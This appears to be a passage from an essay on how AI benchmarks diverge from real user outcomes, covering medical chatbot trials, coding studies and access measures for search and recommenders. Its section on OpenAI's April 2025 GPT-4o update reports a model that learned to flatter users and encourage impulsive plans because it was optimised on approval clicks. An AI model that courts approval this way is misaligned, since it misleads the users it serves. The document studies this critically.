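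Desai and colleagues found that capability tests rank 53 models in similar orders, which would not happen if the tests measured nothing. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far in claiming that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut out outsiders. Their argument about what the tests leave out is stronger.

### An update that users liked

Asking users can fail to fix tests that neglect them if the question is too simple. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

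OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

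The company then tested the update. Its standard evaluations, which it calls "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", generally looked good. A trial with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

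OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The model was trained and evaluated partly on approval clicks, so the trial could not provide an independent check. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. The failure looks mostly extremal, meaning that approval tracks quality over the usual range but can stop doing so when a model is pushed hard to earn it. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but an answer can also win approval by being agreeable.

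OpenAI gave no figures for how much weight the clicks had and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so approval may have been only part of the cause. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to change its decision rule so that testers' concerns could block a release even when the numbers look good. The episode also shows why users' reactions should not be treated as equivalent to their results. Similarly, when California switched from measuring delay to measuring miles driven, it still did not measure what people could reach.

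### Rewarding people for tokens

In early 2026, executives at some technology companies began promoting high consumption of AI tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) as a mark of strong employees, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). This is rather like a transport agency ranking residents by how far they drive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

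A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that total use was over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which works out at about 700 million per employee. Some staff padded their totals by leaving AI agents running for hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

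Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company scrapped in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several thought managers were watching it anyway. A measure can evidently become a target without any formal reward, much as American cities follow LOS grades though no federal rule requires it.

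This is a clear example of the adversarial mechanism, although nobody has published a count of the wasted tokens. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of it the cobra effect, after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

One argument for the leaderboards is that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive, as Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised Amazon's approach, told Roytburg. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. One manager's estimate for one engineer is weak evidence. That engineer was also presumably trying to get work done, so his result gives no reason to expect the same from people who were trying to use tokens.

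In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) wrote that it is best to judge people by long-term outcomes. These arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends, so parts of the company had used token counts, adoption of AI tools and numbers of code changes instead. Terkowitz called such metrics "deeply flawed" and warned that they could raise costs and complexity if they became targets. But he also wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and he did not abandon them.

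The memo gives no figures for that correlation. Even if it is strong, good teams may simply have adopted AI earlier, in which case pushing other teams to use more would achieve less than the correlation suggests. Osmonbekov also reports Terkowitz's more useful suggestion that managers look at the people who use AI least and most, find out why the first group holds back, and check whether the second group's output is rising too. Managers can then use the count to decide where to look, as engineers use delay to find signals that need retiming.

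### Why benchmarks survive the criticism

Benchmarks are popular for many of the same reasons as level of service (LOS), including low cost. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in about 1,050 hours of computing, equivalent to running one high-end chip for six weeks. Observing people using 53 models for real work would take far longer and cost far more.

Benchmarks are also repeatable. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI researchers can copy each other's code, data and models, and that standard datasets let them quickly confirm or reject a claim. But different implementations of the same method can perform quite differently. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, a large earlier benchmarking project, on the three models and 14 benchmarks they shared. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks,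 but only 0.25 on the four where formatting mattered. Two laboratories can therefore run the same test and disagree about which model is better, although publishing the exact settings should prevent most of this.

Comparability is probably the hardest advantage of public tests to replace. A company can learn about its product by studying its own customers, but outsiders cannot easily compare the result with a rival's. Even a flawed public test lets buyers, regulators and sceptical researchers check a company's claims about its model.

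How well a benchmark predicts useful performance depends on the benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of writing a correct database query from a request in plain English, which is a complete job that people need done. A high score on that task should be strong evidence of usefulness, at least for databases like those in the test. For broader abilities, the agreement among capability benchmarks suggests that they measure something general, which should help with many kinds of work. It takes trials with human users to find out whether that help reaches the person using the system.

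## Trials that compare AI test scores with what users achieve

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots that do well on medical questions help people make better decisions about their health. The trial, which involved 1,298 people in the UK, measured how well three chatbots assessed medical problems alone and how well people assessed the same problems with a chatbot's help. Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the audit of 445 benchmark papers.

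### Ten medical problems

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could come up at home. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best of five responses to each scenario, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had in mind.

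The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any one person. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same questions. In a further test, they had a second language model play the patient and consult the chatbot.

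| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that roughly 45 to 48% of the control group's answers included one. The chatbots seem to have made people worse at this task, and they gave no measurable help in choosing a response, where the groups did not differ significantly.

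The drop from 94.9% probably overstates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The drop is also much smaller for choosing a response, which the models alone got right only a little more than half the time.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found that the chatbots had mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69% of them. The models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than the people using them. About 26 of those points were therefore lost before the chatbot gave its advice, and the other 34 or more were lost between the advice and the user's final answer.

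To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

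Users had trouble telling the chatbots' good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. As with poor access in transport, what people needed existed, but they could not get to it.

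Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that AI has the medical knowledge "but people struggle to get useful advice from it". *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the models, arguing that they had the knowledge to ask the right questions but lacked "the objective to ask". That is plausible, since an exam question already contains the facts a doctor would have to ask for. But better questions would reduce only the losses that occur when users describe their case to the chatbot, and those were the smaller part of the total.

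Scores on an ordinary benchmark were largely unrelated to these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a score above 80% accompanied a success rate below 20% among users. Simulated patients were little better as predictors, since their success at naming conditions had no visible relation to that of real people. This supports Caban's doubts about tests with simulated customers. With only ten scenarios and three models, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest relationship.

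### Newer models and better interviews

The participants used the chatbots in autumn 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. OpenAI responded that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version, according to gutsandgrowth (2026), a medical blog quoting the New York Times. More follow-up questions would help if people answered them, but OpenAI's figure doesn't measure what users achieve. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how often health chatbots seem to misjudge urgency, but the work had no human participants.

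Google has tested whether a chatbot diagnoses symptoms more accurately when it leads the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user guide the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before suggesting up to five diagnoses. The researchers checked the suggestions against diagnoses that users said a clinician had given them. The interviewing versions were right in roughly 72 to 78% of cases and were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one. They also did better than doctors who read the same conversations.

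Interviewing users therefore seems to recover much of the information they leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it, so the study does not cover the stage where the Oxford participants lost the most.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a benefit to the user. The participants were 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Some got an AI system with minimal instructions, and others got one that guided them step by step. In a survey afterwards, 57.0% of people felt prepared with the minimal version and 73.8% with the guided one. Both versions used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a benchmark score for the model could not have predicted this difference.

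The study did not compare users with people who prepared without AI, and feeling prepared does not guarantee a useful appointment. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but received immediate survey answers for only 460 conversations, and follow-up answers two weeks later for 95. Doctors who reviewed some of the conversations also preferred the guided version, but their ratings were not significantly correlated with the users' own. An expert's approval of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it served the patient, although neither rating measures what happened at the appointment.

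On this evidence, companies can reduce the gap that the Oxford trial found, but nobody has shown that it has closed for members of the public who have to decide what to do.

### When users do benefit

Some trials have found large gains. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model gave the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

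These users clearly benefited from the models' medical knowledge. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggestion makes sense, so they probably do better than the general public at both stages. The trial had only 34 students in each group, but the difference is too large for chance to explain easily.

Working clinicians have also benefited from AI. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied 39,849 patient visits to test AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work during a visit. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool doesn't rely on a patient to know what to type, which may explain part of its success. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and fewer errors in the records do not necessarily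 mean that patients recovered faster.

High test scores therefore seem most useful when someone can give the model the right information and check its answer. Experienced programmers should be able to do both, but the first major trial with them had a surprising result.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 developers. They completed 246 tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience, according to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The slowdown would have been hard to predict from a popular coding benchmark, where the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems on their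 own. The developers had also expected AI to speed them up.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which one compared to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment.

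In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 20%. If the developer leaves those two out of the experiment because they would be painful to do by hand, the measured saving would be only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The estimated time saving was 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they held back were presumably the ones where they expected the most help.

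Time saved is also an incomplete measure of benefit. Some developers told METR that they attempted different tasks when they had AI, much as people make different trips when a road is faster. In a later survey, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This is close to the distinction between mobility and access. But answers about value are still self-reports, and METR's first trial gives good reason to distrust developers' estimates of their own gains.

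Researchers can avoid the recruitment problem by studying work already done. Epoch AI estimated the effort behind each day's work by 41 contributors to a software project. The share of days worth at least 12 hours of effort rose from about 7% in the second half of 2025 to 25% in spring 2026. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this evidence is suggestive but not causal, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

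### Code that passes and code that gets accepted

METR has also compared a benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code. The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source software projects and counts a problem as solved if the AI's code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reviews proposed code and decides whether to accept it.

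METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each piece. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would therefore get 50%.

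Even on this more generous scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

The comparison disadvantages the AI systems in one respect, because they had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study also included no model newer than September 2025.

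OpenAI points out that automated tests written to check one particular solution may also reject other valid ones. METR looked for this by giving the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. In this sample, the tests were too lenient much more often than they were too strict.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, and it also produced many more solutions that both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers. There was weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automated score. A buyer could reasonably have used the benchmark to choose between those two models, but not to predict how much of their code would be usable.

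Comparing models from different companies is riskier. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the automated tests do not measure.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to score code by the maintainers' standards. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each creating its tasks and scoring guides, which cover criteria including correctness and whether a change damages existing features. That is at least 800 hours of expert work, but developers can reuse the guides for each new model. It may also be easier to tune a model to a written guide than to satisfy a maintainer who can raise new objections.

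### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. Engagement is easy to record, but people can react to posts they would rather not have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the engagement-based ranking on Twitter, now called X, with a feed that showed the newest posts first and with a ranking based on what users said they wanted.

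Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. By their own account, the algorithm served them poorly, even if it increased engagement. The finding about preferences covers only political posts, so it does not show that users would have been happier with the newest-first feed as a whole.

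Ranking by stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Milli and colleagues conclude that a ranking should balance engagement and stated preferences. This is sensible because both measures are flawed, but neither shows whether a post informed anyone. People might say they want agreeable posts for the same reason they gave a flattering version of ChatGPT a thumbs-up.

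### What these studies cost and how long they last

In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, Mahdi likens testing AI with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Clinical trials are a fair standard of evidence for AI, but a drug stays the same after its trial, while companies replace AI models every few months.

| Design | Main cost | When the result dates | Could it cover every new model? |
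| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People assess written medical scenarios with a chatbot | About £2,900 in payments to participants, plus the time of seven doctors and the researchers | When people move to a newer model | Yes, for major releases: collecting the answers took eight weeks |
| App users discuss their own health with different versions of an agent | Six to ten months of data collection; over 250 hours of clinicians' time in the Fitbit study | Possibly before the study ends | No, and few organisations have a suitable app |
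| Clinicians use a tool with patients | Staff time and expert review for thousands of visits | Often before publication | No |
| Developers work with and without AI | $50 to $150 per developer-hour | Within months | No, because too many developers refuse to work without AI |
| Maintainers review AI-written code | Hourly pay for scarce experts | When a new model writes different code | Only for a few important models, unless a scoring guide replaces live review |
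| Users judge differently ranked posts | A survey of users | When the service changes its algorithm | Yes for the service itself, but harder for outsiders |

The Oxford design is cheaper than one might expect. A company could repeat it before each major release with fresh scenarios, since the old ones could end up in training data. Trials in clinics are much slower. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a randomised trial of AI Consult, with nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics, came out in summer 2026. The tool used GPT-4o, which the Oxford trial had included two years earlier.

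Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used 11,628 publications to measure the delay between a model's release and the publication of research on it. Only 84 of the publications, or 0.7%, were randomised trials. The typical trial was published 21 months after the release of the model it tested, compared with three months for the typical preprint. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version precisely enough for readers to identify it.

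Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag behind current models mostly because of which models researchers choose, not because trials are slow. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other kinds of research. But this comparison includes only 22 trials, and it may not separate the two explanations. If a trial starts with a current model but takes so long that the developer abandons the model family, the researchers will seem to have chosen the model poorly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model, which would help with either problem.

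*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a design that would suit such replacements. A doctor reads a written case and submits a treatment plan, then sees a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and can revise the plan. A program scores both versions with no information about which came first. Researchers could repeat this with a new model fairly quickly, although they would still need doctors who had not seen the cases. They would also need to check the program's scores against expert judgement from time to time, since an AI system could help doctors write higher-scoring plans without helping their patients.

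## Access measures already applied to search, recommendation and other systems

Trials with users are expensive and soon out of date. An access measure is usually cheaper, because researchers can calculate it from the system itself plus some assumptions about what people might do with it. Computer scientists have built such measures for search engines, recommendation systems and AI assistants. They took the formulas for search engines directly from transport planning.

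### Documents as destinations

*Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (Azzopardi and Vinay, 2024), written in 2008 and later posted online, compares a search engine to a bus stop where every possible route is available. Typing a query is like choosing a bus, and the results are the stops along its route.

| Transport | Search |
| --- | --- |
| City | Collection of documents |
| Place worth reaching | Document |
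| Bus route | Ranked results for one query |
| Distance along the route | Document's position in the results |
| How far a passenger will travel | How far down the results a user will look |
| Passenger's starting point | No counterpart, since a user can type any query at any time |

Their formula has the same form as the transport one:

Access to a document = o₁ · f(r₁) + o₂ · f(r₂) + o₃ · f(r₃) + …

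Here o₁ is how likely people are to type the first query, and r₁ is the document's position in the results for it. In the cumulative version, f is 1 down to some position, such as tenth, and 0 below it. In the gravity version, f is 1/rᵝ, where β sets how quickly f falls as the document moves down the results.

An invented example has two pages on a council's website and three queries, with β set to 1.

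| | "bus times" (50% of searches) | "bus pass" (30%) | "student discounts" (20%) | Cumulative, top 10 | Gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel guide | 3rd | 8th | 40th | 0.80 | 0.209 |
| Bus pass form | 12th | 1st | 15th | 0.30 | 0.355 |

The guide is easier to find by the first measure, but the form is easier to find by the second, so the choice of formula matters as much here as it does for homes and jobs.

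Hansen's score describes a home and rises with the number of jobs within reach, but this score, which later researchers call retrievability, describes a document. It resembles a count of the people who can easily get to a particular shop, including those who have no wish to go there. Azzopardi and Vinay note that spam pages can score highly by appearing in the results for many queries.

### Does more equal access improve search?

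Researchers often summarise retrievability with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every document is equally easy to retrieve and 1 if the search engine always returns the same document. Some researchers have suggested that reducing this inequality would also improve the results, but this can be true only up to a point, because an engine that returned documents at random would score 0 and be useless.

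Wilkie and Azzopardi (2014), in *A Retrievability Analysis*, tested the idea on four ranking methods and five collections, using about 50 million queries. They varied one setting in each method and compared the Gini coefficient with ten measures of search quality. Results were mixed on the eight established or similar measures, and more inequality sometimes went with better results. The other two measures estimate how much useful material people get for the reading they do. On both, lower inequality went with better results in all 20 combinations of method and collection, and 35 of the 40 correlations were statistically significant.

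The likely reason is document length. Relevant documents in these test collections are longer than average, so most quality measures give higher scores to an engine that favours long documents. The two newer measures also account for the effort of reading them. Three of the four settings control how much the engine favours long documents, so the finding may not extend to other causes of inequality. Still, the access measure's closest agreement was with the quality measures that account for the user's effort, which is encouraging.

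Wilkie and Azzopardi also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted documents that were hard to retrieve. With one ranking method that strongly favoured some documents, the researchers could delete up to 80% of the least retrievable ones without significantly lowering the quality scores. Perhaps nobody needed those documents, or perhaps some people did but their queries were not in the test set. Quality scores based on a fixed set of queries cannot show which explanation is correct.

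*Findability* (Sinha, Mall and Roy, 2023) uses a different measure, which deals with unwanted results by averaging a document's score over only the queries for which it is relevant. If the bus pass form is relevant only to "bus pass", where it comes first, its findability is 1, the maximum. If the travel guide is relevant only to "bus times", where it comes third, its findability is 0.33. On three large collections, the correlation between findability and retrievability was between −0.13 and 0.04, so documents that are easy to retrieve in general are not noticeably easier to find for people who need them.

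Both measures depend on realistic queries. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, warn that many studies generate queries automatically without checking that they resemble what real users type. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, avoided this problem by using about 101,000 real Bing queries. They compared five ranking methods on 8.8 million short passages. BM25, an older method based on matching words, produced the most unequal access and the least relevant results, while a neural method called SPLADE did best on both.

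Chang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the plain Gini coefficient can penalise good search engines, because some documents are useful for more queries than others. They therefore measured inequality within 5,000 groups of similar queries and averaged the results. SPLADE now had the highest inequality of the five, at 0.31, but the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.30. An agency that compares access across a whole region has a similar problem, since some of the inequality between a city centre and a remote village is unavoidable.

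Findability has helped reveal a fault in newer search engines, which learn from documents that people have marked as relevant. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) suspected that these engines also learn which kinds of document people tend to mark. To test this, they added a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the rest. After training, the engines had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. BM25, which does not learn from marked documents, was unaffected.

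Three widely used neural models showed a similar bias without any artificial tag. They favoured comprehensive summaries of mainstream topics and made niche or highly technical documents harder to find, even relevant ones. The gap remained when Valentini and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise similar documents. A good average quality score could hide this bias because test collections contain few queries for the neglected documents. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that researchers can predict some of these blind spots from the model's internal representation of documents, before anyone runs a query.

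Access measures supplement relevance scores in search rather than replace them. Azzopardi and Vinay proposed theirs as a complement, and Chang and colleagues still reported both in 2025. This seems right for retrievability, which does not measure whether anybody wants the document. Findability is a better candidate for measuring search quality, but it requires knowing which queries each document is relevant to, and the same requirement makes ordinary quality scores laborious to produce.

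### What users can get a recommender to show

Developers usually judge a recommendation system by how accurately it predicts people's ratings or clicks. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) asked instead what a user could get the system to recommend. They call an item reachable if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. A user's "recourse" is the share of unseen items that the user can reach, and "availability" is the share of all items that at least one user can reach. They also measure the difficulty of recourse by how far the user's ratings would have to change. Recourse is closer than retrievability to access in transport, because it is a property of the person.

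The study covered matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each film and each user with a list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies each of the film's numbers by the user's matching number and adds up the results. In an invented example, each film has one number for comedy and one for action, and the user's matching numbers are p and q.

| Film | Comedy | Action | Predicted rating |
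| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3p |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3q |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | p + q |

Film D's predicted rating is always the average of the other three, so it can never be higher than all of them. A system that recommends only the film with the highest prediction will never recommend D, whatever the user does. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that if all the films are plotted as points, the ones the system can recommend are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. D is not a corner because it lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C.

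On a dataset of 10,681 films, a model with 16 numbers per film made only about 60% of them available to people who had seen fewer than 100. Models with 256 or 512 numbers per film made about 99% available. These percentages are minimums, so some of the other 40% may also be available. The films found unavailable tended to be less popular, and that gap in popularity could widen over time because users cannot rate films they never see.

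The larger models also required more of the user. When people could rate only five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse. Rating five random films gave them slightly more recourse than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. Availability alone can therefore mislead, much as a count of jobs misleads if it ignores the length of the journey.

Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the measure to systems that choose partly at random. For each user and item, they calculate the highest probability of recommendation that the user could bring about:

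Maximum reachability = the largest value of P(system recommends the item), over all changes the user may make

They also proved that improving access need not reduce accuracy. In the example, the developer could add a third number to each film: 0 for A and B, 3 for C and √7 (about 2.65) for D. If every user's third number starts at 0, all the predictions stay the same. If new ratings then move a user's numbers to 1, 1 and 2.65, film D scores 9, C scores 7.9, and A and B score 3 each, so the system recommends D. The proof assumes that users can change enough different ratings and can enter any number they like. Real systems with five-star ratings are more restrictive, so the result shows only that access and accuracy don't have to conflict.

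In a test on another film dataset, Curmei and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with a similarity-based method, which predicts a film's rating from those of similar films. Both normally favoured films with high average ratings, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.95 respectively. When the researchers assumed that users did everything possible to reach each film, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but stayed at 0.94 for the similarity-based method, so users of that method could do little to escape its bias towards highly rated films. Matrix factorisation was also slightly more accurate, so in this case a developer would not have had to choose between accuracy and access.

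Randomness complicates the measure. It can give obscure films a better chance, but it gives users little extra influence because they do not control it. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that randomness can also increase how much other people's behaviour affects what a user sees.

A more recent test treats systems as black boxes, so it can cover more complex ones. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pose as users and try to get a recommender to show particular items. After 200 rounds, their best method had found only about 55% of the targets. A more capable agent might have found more, so this is not the strict upper limit they call it. The algebraic approach can prove that an item is unreachable, but only for fairly simple models.

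Reachability also counts changes people would not want to make, such as giving five stars to films they hated. Systems that let users edit a written description of their tastes could avoid this, and *SteerEval* (2026) offers a way to evaluate how well such edits work. For now, these measures at best supplement predictive accuracy, which standard benchmarks still emphasize heavily, according to Zhou and colleagues.

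### Rewarding an assistant for what people can do

Some researchers have gone further and trained AI systems to increase what a person can bring about, which they call the person's empowerment. The definition comes from information theory:

Empowerment = the largest possible value of I(actions; resulting state)

I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's next few actions determine the state that follows. The "largest possible value" is taken over all the ways the person might choose those actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can get to eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, and an assistant that unlocks eight more raises it to 4. If the result is random and the person's actions don't affect it, empowerment is 0.

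Empowerment resembles a cumulative count of destinations, but with a limit on the number of actions instead of on time. Transport planners count things that people are likely to want, such as jobs, whereas empowerment counts every distinct state equally, so eight empty cupboards count as much as eight shops.

Empowerment is attractive as an objective because the assistant does not need to know what the person wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed it for situations where a person's goal is hard to guess. Calculating empowerment was too slow for continuous movement, so they tested a simpler proxy with people remotely operating a simulated machine. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants with a related objective in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

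In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They reasoned that people have little influence over the outcome while writing routine code, because what comes next is predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop when there is a real choice to make.

The assistant was trained on programs that people had already written. A language model estimated how predictable each continuation was, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 30%. The first two together have a probability of 85.5%, but adding the third reduces this to about 26%, so the assistant suggests only the first two.

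In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test on difficult programming problems, the method nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate, with an average increase of 192% over one conventionally trained assistant. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because simulated users predicted real ones poorly in the Oxford medical trial. The results with real people are more convincing, but they mostly measure which assistant people preferred and how much of its output they kept.

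In this experiment the access measure replaced an older one only in training, where it removed the need for people to rate the assistant's suggestions. Ellis and colleagues still judged the finished assistant by success rates and user preferences. That was a sensible safeguard, because they trained on predictability, which only approximates empowerment, and a higher training score would not have shown that anyone benefited.

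*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identified 106 layouts of a simulated environment in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced that of a bystander. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user do significantly worse. Martens's objection to raising average access applies here too, because adding up everyone's scores does not settle how much one person should give up for another.

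*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard definition of empowerment for ignoring this problem of combining several people's interests. It adds that the definition ignores whether people achieve their goals, and their limited ability to work out what to do. That limited ability matters for chatbots, because a perfectly rational patient in the Oxford trial might have got the right diagnosis by asking the right questions, and so would have had high empowerment, but most real users did not get it. The paper proposes a replacement measure of human power meant to deal with all three problems.

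### Traffic signals and route planning

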